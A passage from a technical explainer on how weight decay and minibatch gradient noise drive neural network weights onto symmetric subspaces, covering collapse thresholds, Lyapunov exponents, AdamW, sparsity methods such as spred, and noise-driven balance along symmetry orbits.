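Near the origin the loss is approximately ½ − abc, so it falls only with the cube of the weights, while the penalty grows with their square. The origin is therefore a local minimum for every γ above zero. Equivalently, the smallest penalty for weights with product abc = v is (3γ/2)|v|^(2/3), which has infinite slope at v = 0. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025), which splits each network weight into D factors, uses the general form of this penalty, proportional to |v|^(2/D).

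A nonzero solution also exists if γ is small enough. All three weights then have the same size t, with t − t⁴ = γ. For γ = 0.1 the fitted solution has t ≈ 0.96 and abc ≈ 0.90, almost the same as in the two-weight model, but a run that starts with three equal weights below about 0.1 shrinks to zero. At γ ≈ 0.40 the origin becomes the lower of the two minima, although the fitted solution still has abc = 0.5. At γ ≈ 0.47 the fitted solution disappears, and the output jumps from 0.25 to zero instead of declining smoothly as in the two-weight model. Reducing γ again does not bring the weights back, since the origin remains a local minimum.

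*Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) proves a similar one-way property for deep linear networks, which multiply three or more matrices and have no activation functions. The setting is matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries. For each rank r, the paper defines a region of nearly balanced, bounded weights whose matrices have approximately rank r or less. If weight decay and step size are small enough, once SGD enters this region, it never leaves. For r ≥ 1, it also eventually enters the region from any starting point.

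SGD cannot leave the low-rank region for the same reason as in the three-weight example: along a direction with a very small singular value, the gradient of the loss is much smaller than the decay. SGD enters the region by chance. If it draws only entries from the same r columns for long enough, the remaining columns receive only decay and shrink almost to zero. This cannot happen in full-batch training, which uses all the training entries at every step, so it can stay at a solution whose rank is too high.

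Wang and Jacot's experiment used a 2×2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal, 0.25 in one off-diagonal position and the other entry missing. Filling in 4 gives a matrix of rank one. They trained a three-layer network of width 100 with γ = 0.2 and, after a gentler start, a step size of 0.2. Around step 2,000 the second singular value collapsed. They also branched off runs at various times and continued them with γ a hundred times smaller, so that the network could fit the data. Only the branches that started after the collapse recovered the missing entry. In a harder version with 0.1 in place of 0.25, none of five three-layer networks jumped during 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did.

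The theorem does not predict well how long a jump takes. It shows that the probability of entering the rank-one region of a 2 × 2 matrix within T steps is at least 2⁻ᵀ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, T is of order 50 for the settings above, so this bound is about 10⁻¹⁵, yet the jump came after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot concede that the average wait can be absurdly long. Their proof also assumes that SGD can draw the same entry repeatedly, whereas training usually uses each example once per pass through the shuffled data. Since SGD cannot leave the rank-one region once it enters, a long enough run ends with rank one or less even when the data require a higher rank.

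### Equal weights and unequal splits

Under a mirror symmetry, weight decay can also make weights equal but nonzero, as in Ziyin's example loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + (γ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). Setting both derivatives to zero and subtracting one from the other gives γ(w₁ − w₂) = 0, so the weights are equal at the minimum for any positive γ. Their common value is 2/(4 + γ), which is 0.49 for γ = 0.1 and 0.14 for γ = 10. Swapping the weights leaves their sum unchanged, so weight decay shrinks the sum without making it zero, as in ridge regression.

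ReLU networks are a harder case for the claim that weight decay produces duplicate units. Let two units have incoming weights a₁w and a₂w, where w is a vector of length one and a₁ and a₂ are positive, and let their outgoing weights u₁ and u₂ be positive numbers. Together they compute

(a₁u₁ + a₂u₂)·ReLU(w·x)

If each unit is balanced, with aᵢ = uᵢ, the penalty is γ(a₁u₁ + a₂u₂), so it depends only on the sum of the two products. When this sum is 1 and the units are identical, all four weights are about 0.71 and their squares add up to 2. The squares also add up to 2 if one unit has a = u = 1 and the other is zero, or if the products are split in between, such as 0.9 and 0.1. These networks all compute the same function with the same penalty, so weight decay does not pull the two units towards each other.

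Projecting onto the exchange mirror still shortens the vector, as the first premise requires, but it also changes the function. Averaging the unit with a = u = 1 and its vanished partner gives two units with a = u = ½, which reduces the sum of au from 1 to ½. Part 4 of the theorem still holds, but if these two units alone have to fit a signal s, all minima lie on the exchange mirror only when γ is at least s, at which point both units are zero. Weight decay alone can therefore explain why ReLU units align in direction or disappear, but not why they would be exact copies of each other.

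### Decoupled weight decay

The derivations so far treat weight decay as part of an objective that training minimises. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that this is correct for plain SGD but not for Adam. If γθ is added to the gradient before Adam rescales it, a weight with a highly variable gradient receives less decay, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed AdamW, which keeps the decay outside the rescaling:

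θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηγθₜ

Here m is the running average of a weight's gradient, v is the running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

Adam with the penalty inside the gradient still rests where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, so the thresholds above still hold. AdamW changes the balance near a mirror, because the gradient and √v both shrink in proportion to the distance d, so their ratio does not shrink, but the decay step ηγθ does. In the two-weight model with s = 1 and γ = 1.2, full-batch AdamW with a small step size moves both weights outward by about η per step as long as they are too small, and decay moves them back by ηγ times their size. The two steps cancel when u = w = 1/γ ≈ 0.83, which gives a product of 0.69, whereas SGD with the same γ ends at zero. Decay could hold the weights at the origin only if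 the gradients were small enough for ε to dominate the denominator, or if γ were of order s/ε. Minibatch noise raises √v relative to m, so it lowers the value at which the weights settle.

Kobayashi and colleagues find that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW with weight decay γ comes to rest at the stationary points of a loss with a squared penalty of a different strength. We can estimate that strength for training without gradient noise. AdamW rests where m/(√v + ε) = −γθ, which for small γθ requires a gradient of about −εγθ. The equivalent penalty therefore has strength εγ. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and the common choice γ = 0.1, this is 10⁻⁹, too weak to remove anything with a measurable signal.

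Kobayashi and colleagues varied the weight decay on the attention layers of three transformers trained with AdamW: a small two-layer model that had to recall pairs of symbols, a 125-million-parameter language model and an image classifier. In all three, stronger decay lowered the rank of the product of the query and key matrices and of the product of the value and output matrices. In the two-layer model, the factors also became balanced, and did so faster under stronger decay. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of the total, which can fall without any singular value reaching zero. The experiments therefore support a pull towards unequal singular values under AdamW, but not an exact threshold.

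### Building in a symmetry to obtain zeros

The same mathematics gives a method for making networks sparse. Applying gradient descent directly to an L1 penalty rarely produces zeros, because the penalty's slope jumps from −1 to +1 at zero and the weights overshoot. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) instead replace each weight v with a product uw and apply ordinary weight decay to u and w. They prove that, for any differentiable loss, the local minima of the new objective match those of the L1 problem, so the extra weights add no bad minima. Grandvalet had proposed an approximate version in 1998, and in 2017 Hoff proved that the minima match for linear models.

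On a lasso problem with a known solution, spred reproduced the solution at every level of sparsity, while gradient descent on the L1 penalty never reached a sparse one. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ziyin and Wang kept only one in 500 weights and still got more than 90% accuracy. This was about five times sparser than competing methods at that accuracy, and spred added less than 5% to the time per training step. They also classified tumours and other tissue from about 40,000 gene measurements on roughly 300 samples. Spred beat a standard feature-selection method on five of six datasets, though accuracies were still low, from 19% to 60%. In practice, training stops before small weights reach exactly zero, so Ziyin and Wang recommend a cut-off of about 10⁻³ for neural networks.

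Ziyin's paper on symmetry generalises this to other constraints under the name DCS, for "differentiable constraint by symmetry". To push Pθ towards zero, it writes the parameters as

θ = (I − P)v + (Pw) ⊙ (Pu)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and applies weight decay to w and u. The formula works when P picks out individual weights, but not for every mirror. For the mirror θ₁ = θ₂, both Pw and Pu are multiples of (1, −1), and their entrywise product is a multiple of (1, 1). The two weights would then be equal whatever the data required. Multiplying the components of w and u along the directions perpendicular to the mirror, and not the raw entries, avoids this. Ziyin's experiment with a ResNet-18 covers only the case in which P includes every weight, which is identical to spred.

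One can also threshold singular values without a second factor. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) replaces the decay step of AdamW with one that subtracts the same small constant from every singular value of a weight matrix, whereas ordinary decay multiplies them all by the same factor. In a language model with 257 million parameters, one setting of this method more than halved the effective rank, a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread, and raised the validation loss by 1.1%. With up to 4% extra loss allowed, a model with 500 million parameters could be compressed by a factor of 1.89 after this method, compared with 1.14 after standard weight decay. A single step may not produce exact zeros, because subtracting the constant from a smaller singular value overshoots zero.

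## How gradient noise pulls parameters onto a symmetric subspace

Gradient noise can make a symmetric subspace attract nearby weights without any weight decay, even where the training loss falls in the direction away from the subspace. The effect depends on how the noise changes with the distance d from the subspace. Close to a mirror with a single perpendicular direction, the loss on one example changes by ½ξ(x)d², so a step of SGD gives

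dₜ₊₁ = |1 − η(ξ + γ)|·dₜ

where ξ is the average of ξ(x) over the minibatch. Each step thus multiplies the distance by a random factor.

### Noise that adds and noise that multiplies

Suppose the average loss pushes the weights away from the subspace by 1% per step, and each step also adds a random number with standard deviation 0.001, regardless of their distance from it. A run that starts exactly on the subspace leaves it at the first step, and after about 270 steps its typical distance is 0.1. Without noise, the run would stay on the subspace forever. This is the usual reason for expecting noise to help SGD escape saddles. Noise proportional to the distance is zero on the subspace, so it cannot move the weights off it.

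*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two types of saddle by the gradients of single examples. At a Type-I saddle, these gradients still differ from zero. At a Type-II saddle, every example has zero gradient in every direction where the average loss is flat or curves down. A single ReLU unit u·ReLU(w·x) has both types. If u = 0 and w is a nonzero vector perpendicular to the average of xy over the examples that activate the unit, the full gradient is zero, but a single example still pushes u up or down. If w = 0 as well, every example has zero gradient.

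In one experiment with a ReLU network, every run that began near a Type-I saddle started to escape immediately. Runs that began near a Type-II saddle created by the exchange symmetry between hidden units started to escape much later. The point where all weights and biases are zero is also provably a Type-II saddle in a network of any depth, unless it is a local minimum. Networks that start with small weights therefore start near such a saddle.

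### The average logarithm decides

The logarithm turns the product of random factors into a sum:

log dₜ = log d₀ + the sum over all steps of log|1 − η(ξ + γ)|

If SGD draws its minibatches independently, the law of large numbers makes the average term approach its expected value, the Lyapunov exponent

Λ = E log|1 − η(ξ + γ)|

The distance shrinks toward zero if Λ is negative and grows if Λ is positive. Ziyin applies this criterion to mirror symmetries in the paper on symmetry.

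The logarithm also shows why noise pulls parameters toward the subspace. A 20% loss followed by a 20% gain leaves 96% of the original amount. In general, positive factors with a given mean have a smaller average logarithm when they are more spread out. Noise spreads out the factors without changing the mean of ξ, so it lowers Λ as long as the factors stay positive.

The two-weight model f(x) = uwx gives a concrete case. Take two examples with x = 1 and targets 2.2 and −2, so the signal s is 0.1. At the origin, the curvature across the mirror u = −w is −xy, which is −2.2 for one example and 2 for the other. Its average is −0.1, so full-batch gradient descent multiplies u + w by 1 + 0.1η at each step and leaves the origin at any step size. SGD with B = 1 and no weight decay multiplies u + w by 1 + 2.2η or by 1 − 2η, with equal probability, so

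Λ = ½ log|(1 + 2.2η)(1 − 2η)| = ½ log|1 + 0.2η − 4.4η²|

This is negative for step sizes between about 0.045 and 0.70. At η = 0.1, the two factors are 1.22 and 0.8. Their mean is 1.01, but their product is 0.976, so one step of each kind brings the weights 2.4% closer to the mirror.

Over 1,000 steps, the typical distance from the mirror falls to about five millionths of its starting value, while the mean distance grows 21,000-fold. The mean grows because of rare runs, fewer than one in ten billion, that draw the target 2.2 about 604 times. About 4% of runs end farther from the mirror than they began. If training instead uses each example once per pass, as is common, every pass multiplies the distance by exactly 0.976, so no run drifts away.

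Collapse raises this model's training loss only slightly, from 2.205 at the best fit, uw = 0.1, to 2.21 at the origin. Noise can hold the weights at the saddle because the slope the model would learn explains only 0.2% of the variation in the targets.

### Step size, batch size and weight decay

Expanding the logarithm to second order in η gives a simpler condition for collapse, which Ziyin states for mirrors in general:

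η > −2E[ξ + γ] / E[(ξ + γ)²]

The numerator measures how strongly the average loss pushes the weights away, and the denominator is mostly the variance of the curvature between minibatches. In the example, the curvatures of single examples have variance 4.41, so the curvature of a minibatch of B examples has variance 4.41/B. The condition gives a threshold of 0.045 for B = 1 and 0.70 for B = 16. For B = 16, the exact Λ changes sign at about 0.65, so the approximate threshold is already 8% too high.

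Weight decay and noise reinforce each other. With γ = 0.05, half the value full-batch gradient descent would need to make the origin a minimum, the threshold for B = 1 falls from 0.045 to about 0.023. Ziyin and colleagues observed the two effects together in an experiment with spred, which applies weight decay to the two factors of each weight. On a problem with 200 inputs whose lasso solution sets half of the coefficients to zero, spred found this solution at a small learning rate. At a large learning rate, it set more coefficients to zero than the penalty alone would, although each extra zero is a saddle of the objective.

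### Why the average distance is the wrong test

A sequence converges in probability to a point if, for every ε > 0, the chance of being farther than ε from the point goes to zero. Studies of the stability of SGD often use a stricter test, which requires the mean distance, or the mean of a power of it, to go to zero. In the example at η = 0.5, a step on the target −2 multiplies u + w by zero, and a step on the target 2.2 multiplies it by 2.1. The chance that u + w is still nonzero after t steps is 2⁻ᵗ, yet its mean size grows by 5% per step. After 100 steps, almost every run is exactly on the mirror, but the mean distance from it is about 130 times its starting value.

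Ziyin and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that the two tests can disagree. They also prove that, under the mean test, SGD never converges to a saddle with negative curvature. Close to the saddle, the average of the weights over many runs moves exactly as in full-batch gradient descent, so it moves away from the saddle for almost every starting point.

One experiment compared the tests on a network with one hidden unit and the swish activation, a smooth relative of ReLU. The loss had a sharp minimum A, a flatter minimum B and a saddle C at zero weights. A generalised best and B worst. A criterion based on mean squared distance predicts that a run starting at A moves to B as the learning rate rises, because B is flatter. Runs from both A and B moved to C instead, and all runs diverged at still larger learning rates. The move to C improved the test error of the runs from B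 at intermediate learning rates.

A negative Λ also makes the mirror attractive in the sense of Chen and colleagues, who require that a run starting close enough to it rarely gets far away. In the example with η = 0.1, the average of d^0.55 stays almost constant from step to step, because ½(1.22^0.55 + 0.8^0.55) is almost exactly 1. A standard inequality then bounds the probability that a run starting at distance d₀ reaches distance ε by about (d₀/ε)^0.55. A run that starts at a hundredth of ε therefore has at most about an 8% chance of reaching ε.

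### Four outcomes at the origin

For the whole model to collapse, u − w must also go to zero. It belongs to the mirror u = w, whose curvatures at the origin have the opposite signs, 2.2 and −2. Ziyin and colleagues show that u + w and u − w evolve separately near the origin, each with its own Lyapunov exponent. For the example with B = 1, this gives four ranges of step size:

| Step size | u + w | u − w | Outcome |
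|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.045 | grows | goes to 0 | the model starts to learn the right slope |
| 0.045 to 0.65 | goes to 0 | goes to 0 | both weights vanish |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | goes to 0 | grows | the slope gets the wrong sign |
| above 0.70 | grows | grows | training is unstable |

Ziyin and colleagues draw a phase diagram of these outcomes for two equally likely examples with xy = 1 and xy = a. They divide the learning phase in two, depending on whether u − w goes to zero in mean square or only in probability. Their conditions imply that some step size makes both weights vanish only if a lies between about −2.62 and −0.38, so the spread between examples must be more than twice the signal. The examples with targets 3 and −1 correspond to a = −1/3, so no step size makes the origin attractive for SGD with B = 1 on that data.

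They also computed the diagram for normally distributed data. With few data points, the boundaries between the phases look like fractals, because Λ is minus infinity at every step size that multiplies the distance by zero on some example. With more points, the boundaries become smooth and the phase with the wrong sign seems to disappear. The boundary at small step sizes looks the same for every sample and dataset size they tried. Larger batches make collapse harder to reach.

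Ziyin and colleagues suggest that the same cause explains why transformers need warm-up, a slow increase of the learning rate at the start of training, since the weights start near a saddle and a small step size lets them leave it. Their experiments with ResNets support this only indirectly.

### The continuous-time version

Chen and colleagues derive the attraction from a stochastic differential equation that approximates SGD. Its simplest case is geometric Brownian motion, a process in which both the drift and the noise are proportional to the current value:

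dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dW

Here W is Brownian motion, μ is the growth rate and ζ is the strength of the noise. The logarithm of θ drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2, so zero is attractive if μ < ζ²/2. The term −ζ²/2 is the continuous counterpart of the shrinkage from multiplying by 1.22 and 0.8.

Near an invariant point at θ = 0 in one dimension, SGD resembles this process. Let L be the training loss and D(θ) the diffusion, which is η/(2B) times the variance of the gradient from one random example. Chen and colleagues prove that the point is attractive if

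L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and not attractive if this sum is negative. In the worked example, L″(0) is −0.1 and D″(0) is 4.41η/B, so the condition is η/B > 0.045. It has no upper limit. At η = 0.8 and B = 1, the differential equation collapses, while SGD itself moves away from the origin because its steps overshoot.

For the loss ¼(θ² − μ)² with noise ζθ, the earlier example of a collapse onto a local maximum, the long-run density of θ is exactly proportional to |θ| to the power 2μ/ζ² − 2, times exp(−θ²/ζ²). For ζ² below μ, the density has two peaks at ±√(μ − ζ²), which noise moves inwards from the minima at ±√μ. Between μ and 2μ, the density is infinite at zero, and runs spend long periods near zero but always leave again. At 2μ, the integral of the density near zero becomes infinite and the distribution collapses onto zero, as predicted from the curvature of −μ there. Chen and colleagues found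 a sudden change at this value in their simulations.

They apply the condition to a single hidden unit u·σ(wx), trained with fresh random errors of amplitude ζ added to the targets at every step. If σ(0) = 0 and σ′(0) > 0, the origin is attractive when

σ′(0)·ηζ²/2 > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ²

The right-hand side is the absolute slope of the line through the origin that best fits the data. With slope 0.1, step size 0.1 and a tanh unit, the variance of the errors must exceed 2. In simulations with 1,000 runs at each noise level, the share of runs that ended within 0.01 of the origin rose abruptly near the predicted threshold.

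### Many perpendicular directions

Flipping a hidden unit's sign reverses many weights together, so noise has two opposite effects on the weights' distance from the mirror. Noise along the line from the mirror to the weights multiplies the distance by a random factor, which lowers its average logarithm and so pulls the weights inwards. Noise perpendicular to this line always increases the distance, by Pythagoras' theorem. To second order, noise changes the average logarithm of the distance in proportion to the perpendicular variance minus the variance along the line.

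The sufficient condition that Chen and colleagues prove for many dimensions has this form. For every unit vector n perpendicular to the subspace and every point on it, they require a positive second derivative along n of

L − ½ tr D⊥ + (1 − δ)nᵀDn

where tr D⊥ is the total diffusion across the subspace, nᵀDn is the part along n, and δ is a small positive margin. The variance along n must also grow at a minimum rate with distance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since some directions can repel while others attract, and the weights may spend most of their time near the attracting ones. If the noise is equally strong in k perpendicular directions, noise alone can satisfy the analogous condition in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* only for k = 1. With more directions, the loss or weight decay has to supply the pull.

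A linear unit u(w·x) with k inputs shows how much this matters. Suppose that the inputs are independent with variance 1, the targets are pure noise with variance σ², and SGD uses small steps on one fresh example at a time. If p is the share of u² in the squared length u² + ‖w‖², the average change per step in the logarithm of the distance from the origin is

½η²σ²(1 + (k − 9)p + 8p²)

With one input and u = w, p is ½ and the bracket is −1, so noise pulls the unit toward zero. With four or more inputs, the bracket is positive for every p, so noise pushes the unit away from zero even though there is nothing to learn. Correlated inputs reduce the effective number of directions, and SGD that reuses a finite dataset can behave differently. Still, the single-unit theorem cannot be extended to units with many inputs just by replacing xy with a vector.

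For a mirror with several directions, Ziyin and colleagues replace the product of numbers with a product of random matrices I − ηH, where H is the minibatch Hessian across the mirror. By a theorem of Furstenberg and Kesten (1960), the growth rate of this product settles to a single value, the maximal Lyapunov exponent. They show that the linearised weights converge in probability from every starting point if the exponent is negative, but not if it is positive. The exponent rarely has a formula, so they simulated a case with two directions, in which the average Hessian had eigenvalues 0.1 and −0.1. The exponent was positive at small step sizes, negative at intermediate ones and positive again at large ones.

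They also estimated thresholds by treating each direction separately. The estimates predicted the loss of rank well in a matrix factorisation problem with 50 inputs, but each example had only one nonzero input, so the directions hardly interacted. The estimates also matched the rank of two-layer networks with 200 inputs and noise in all directions. The calculation for small steps near the origin does not explain this second match.

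### Signals too weak to learn

Chen and colleagues used a two-layer linear network to ask how collapse affects what a network learns. A teacher network with a low-rank matrix generates the training targets, and noise corrupts them. A larger student network learns from these data. Its product matrix has one singular value for each mode, a pair of input and output directions, and the data have a signal strength s̃ in the same mode. Chen and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, that the student starts with balanced layers aligned with the data, and that the gradient noise keeps this alignment. Each singular value ŝ then evolves on its own:

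dŝ = 2ŝ(s̃ + ηζ²/2 − ŝ) dt + 2√(ηζ²)·ŝ dW

When ŝ is small, its logarithm drifts at the rate 2s̃ − ηζ². A mode whose signal s̃ is below ηζ²/2 therefore shrinks to zero, and the student never learns it.

With η = 0.1 and ζ² = 4, the threshold is 0.2. A mode with signal 0.1 typically shrinks by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million, in 1,000 steps. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, the threshold drops to 0.02 and the mode starts to grow, but it needs about 12,500 steps to regain its former size. Training longer at the high rate shrinks weak modes further, so they take longer to grow back after the rate drops.

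Noise in the targets mostly creates modes with small signals, so this selection can improve the fit to new data. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, students trained with more gradient noise had a lower test loss after the learning rate drop. They propose the same mechanism to explain why a long initial phase with a large learning rate helps image classifiers, and they counted fewer distinct units in those classifiers after longer phases. The same threshold applies to weak true modes and modes created by noise, so the benefit depends on the true modes being the strong ones. The assumption about the gradient noise also matters because it excludes the sideways noise that pushes weights away from zero.

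### Far from the mirror, and flat at the mirror

All these conditions apply to weights close to the mirror, so they don't determine whether a run will get there. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, the run does reach the mirror. On the line u = w, each step multiplies both weights by 1 + η(y − u²), where y is the target used in that step. This factor is smaller than its value at the origin, so a run that starts at the minimum, u = w = 0.32, collapses at least as fast as the local calculation predicts. If a network can fit every example exactly, the noise also vanishes at the solution, and a run can stay there even if a distant mirror is attractive.

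Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe a theorem that makes the criterion rigorous for SGD with finite steps. A minimum that fits every example is locally stable if its Lyapunov exponent is negative, and not if it is positive. The theorem requires, among other things, that the minibatch updates share no invariant subspace. Points on a symmetric subspace generally violate this condition, because every minibatch Hessian there splits into the same two blocks. The theorem also does not cover saddles, and Chemnitz and colleagues consider it very hard to go beyond local stability.

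*Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) criticizes the claim that SGD can converge to a maximum for resting on a toy loss, ½ξx². The objection is only partly right, because a smooth loss has this form to leading order near any mirror subspace with one perpendicular direction. Symmetry therefore justifies the toy model there, except when the leading term is zero. The paper relates the time SGD spends near a saddle to the number of vanishing derivatives and the moments of the noise. The criterion can also fail for ReLU units, for which a single curvature ξ(x) may not exist.

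The leading term vanishes at the origin of a product of three or more weights. For f(x) = abcx with x = 1 and three equal weights t > 0, a step on an example with target y multiplies t by about 1 + ηyt when t is small. The logarithm of t then changes on average by

ηst − ½η²E[y²]t²

The signal term is proportional to t and the noise term to t², so the signal term is larger close enough to the origin. With targets 2.2 and −2 and η = 0.1, and including the effect of the model's own output t³, t typically grows whenever it is below about 0.31. The growth is slow, only 0.01% per step at t = 0.01, so a run can stay near the origin for a long time, but without weight decay, noise cannot keep it there. In the two-weight model, the same data and step size drive both weights to zero.

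Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this pull in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. When they trained linear networks with four and six layers from small weights, SGD learned the modes in the same order as full-batch gradient descent, from strongest to weakest, but took longer for each. They conclude that the noise changes the timing of learning but not its course. The experiments are better evidence than their equation for two layers, which contains a constant push away from zero that the invariance of the symmetric subspace rules out. The continuous approximation can also be far off in predicting how long training stays near a saddle. In one comparison, SGD needed about 200 units of training time to learn all modes, while a simulation of the stochastic differential equation needed about 30.

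Ziyin interprets the many small negative Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks as a sign that training ends at saddles. These eigenvalues are weak evidence for collapse, because a network that is still slowly leaving a flat saddle would also have them.

### Momentum and Adam

For small steps, SGD with momentum β acts like plain SGD with step size η/(1 − β), so the plain SGD condition applies with this step size. Let m be the running sum of gradients, with mₜ₊₁ = βmₜ + ξdₜ and dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − ηmₜ₊₁, where d now has a sign. The combination d − ηβm/(1 − β) stays close to d, and each step changes it by −ηξd/(1 − β). For β = 0.9, the threshold in the worked example falls from 0.045 to below 0.005. This argument fails for large steps because m and d then no longer change on separate time scales.

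Adam is harder to analyse because it divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients over roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, or 1,000 for the common setting β₂ = 0.999. Over much shorter periods, √v hardly changes, and Adam behaves like SGD with a separate step size for each weight. Over longer periods, √v shrinks along with the gradients near the mirror, so the noise in each step is again roughly constant in size.

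*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* gives a sufficient condition for Adam and AdamW during a window in which √v stays constant. The condition allows gradients with heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values, but requires training to clip them at a maximum size. It compares the loss gradient, weight decay and noise as Chen and colleagues' condition does, with additional terms for the lag of momentum and for errors in v. If the condition holds throughout a neighbourhood of the mirror, the paper gives an explicit bound on the chance that the weights leave the neighbourhood before they reach a small core around the mirror.

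The same study measured the terms in this condition for pairs of hidden units in a small transformer trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic. The condition held at 50 to 62% of the checkpoints, and the average push was towards the mirror at 63 to 74%. Some phases showed contraction by more than a factor of 1,000. Sudden instabilities interrupted contraction roughly once every 1.4 memory lengths of v, and the guarantee covers a shorter period than the time between two interruptions. These results modestly support trapping in one small model, but they do not separate the effect of gradient noise from that of AdamW's weight decay.

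Ziyin and colleagues also repeated an experiment on noisy data with Adam instead of SGD, using two-layer networks with linear, tanh, ReLU and swish activations. Adam reached low-rank solutions at similar combinations of learning rate and noise level to SGD. This shows that Adam can bring the weights close to a low-rank matrix, but not that it keeps them exactly on the symmetric subspace.

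## What noise selects among equivalent parameters

Gradient noise has two effects on a model with symmetries. If the symmetry is a reflection, noise can pull the weights onto the subspace that the reflection leaves unchanged, where the network loses a unit, a weight matrix loses rank, or two units become identical. Noise also makes the weights drift in a definite direction along the orbit of a continuous symmetry, where every setting computes the same function. This drift often ends at one particular point, where the network may be no simpler than before.

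In a footnote to the paper on mirror symmetry, Ziyin warns against confusing the two: "the constraints are only consequences of the existence of reflection surfaces". Drift along an orbit does not require reflection symmetry. It determines the size of each layer's weights and the sharpness of the loss around them, but it does not change the function or the true value of the local learning coefficient.

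### A conserved quantity that finite steps erase

In the two-weight model f(x) = uwx, let g be the minibatch average of (uwx − y)x. The minibatch gradient is gw for the weight u and gu for the weight w, so one step without weight decay gives

u′ = u − ηgw and w′ = w − ηgu

Squaring both and subtracting gives

u′² − w′² = (1 − η²g²)(u² − w²)

The terms proportional to η cancel because of the rescaling symmetry. Gradient flow contains only those terms, so it conserves u² − w². Noether's theorem describes this link between a continuous symmetry and a conserved quantity. With finite steps, the term η²g² remains, and it shrinks the imbalance u² − w² at every step as long as η|g| is below one, whichever examples the minibatch contains.

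For the two examples with x = 1 and targets 3 and −1, g is −2 or 2 everywhere on the valley floor uw = 1 when B = 1. With η = 0.01, the imbalance there shrinks by 0.04% per step. A run starting with u² − w² = 3 and both weights positive first drops to the floor near (1.82, 0.55), reducing its error by about 63% every 30 steps. It then moves along the floor towards (1, 1), and after about 11,500 steps only 1% of the imbalance remains. Full-batch descent stays close to (1.82, 0.55) because the two values of g average to zero everywhere on the floor.

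With weight decay, the factor becomes (1 − ηγ)² − η²g². For small steps, weight decay removes a fraction 2ηγ of the imbalance per step and noise removes a fraction η²σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of (uwx − y)x across examples. On the valley floor, noise therefore shrinks the imbalance as fast as a weight decay of ησ²/(2B) would, which is 0.02 in this example.

The same calculation works for several linear hidden units between one input and one output. For any two units j and k, the quantity uⱼuₖ − wⱼwₖ also shrinks by the factor 1 − η²g². When all these quantities reach zero, either every unit has uⱼ = wⱼ or every unit has uⱼ = −wⱼ. The units' contributions to the output then have the same sign, so none cancels another. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this result from a general theory of such drifts.

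### Where the noise balances

In the two-weight model, the balance points u = ±w lie on the mirrors, so the example cannot separate drift from collapse. A linear unit u(w·x) with k independent inputs of variance 1 can. Suppose it already fits the data as well as it can, and the remaining errors are independent of the inputs and have variance σ². Then the average change per step is

change in (u² − ‖w‖²) = (η²σ²/B)(‖w‖² − ku²)

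The drift stops where ‖w‖² = ku². With four inputs, the incoming weights then have twice the length of the outgoing weight. Weight decay alone would make the two lengths equal. The only mirror that the rescaling symmetry provides is at u = 0 and w = 0, where the unit vanishes. Noise thus selects a point that is neither balanced in weight nor on that mirror. When both forces act, the ratio ‖w‖²/u² settles at

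(2γ + kησ²/B) / (2γ + ησ²/B)

which lies between 1 and k.

Ziyin and colleagues prove that a balance point exists for any symmetry of the form θ → e^(λA)θ, where A is a symmetric matrix and λ here measures the distance along the orbit. As λ increases, the weights grow in the directions where A has positive eigenvalues, and the gradients there shrink by the same factor. In the directions with negative eigenvalues, the weights shrink and the gradients grow. The noise therefore pushes the weights inward from both ends of the orbit, and exactly one balance point lies between them, except in degenerate cases.

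The balance point can lie at infinity. Normalisation layers make a network insensitive to the overall scale of some weights, so the gradient on each example is perpendicular to those weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, every finite step then makes them longer, and without weight decay to shrink them, they keep growing.

For a two-layer linear network f(x) = UWx at its best fit, with input covariance Σₓ and independent target noise with covariance Σ_ε, the balance condition is

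WΣₓWᵀ / tr Σₓ = UᵀΣ_εU / tr Σ_ε

This fixes the alignment of the layers as well as their relative size. Ziyin and colleagues tested the condition on a network with 30 inputs, 40 hidden units and 30 outputs. Under SGD, the two sides of the condition became nearly equal. Full-batch descent from the same starting point reached solutions more than an order of magnitude away from those of SGD. A tanh network with 40 inputs and unequal target noise also came close to satisfying the condition under SGD but not under full-batch descent, although the theorem does not cover this network.

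Drift along an orbit can make training more stable. In a rank-one factorisation problem, a run started from a standard initialisation diverged at step size 0.008. Training first for 5,000 steps at 0.001 let noise move the weights to a flatter part of the orbit, after which a step size of 0.008 worked. Ziyin and colleagues offer this as a reason for learning-rate warm-up, an alternative to the view that warm-up helps training escape the saddle at zero weights. They also found that SGD moved toward sharper solutions on some data, so noise does not always lead to flatter ones.

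### The entropic term

Balance points can also be found as the minima of a modified loss. Write g for the gradient of a loss L and H for its Hessian. After time η, gradient flow reaches

θ − ηg + ½η²Hg

up to terms of order η³. One gradient descent step of size η reaches θ − ηg and lacks the last term. Gradient flow on a slightly different loss, however, reproduces the step to this order:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

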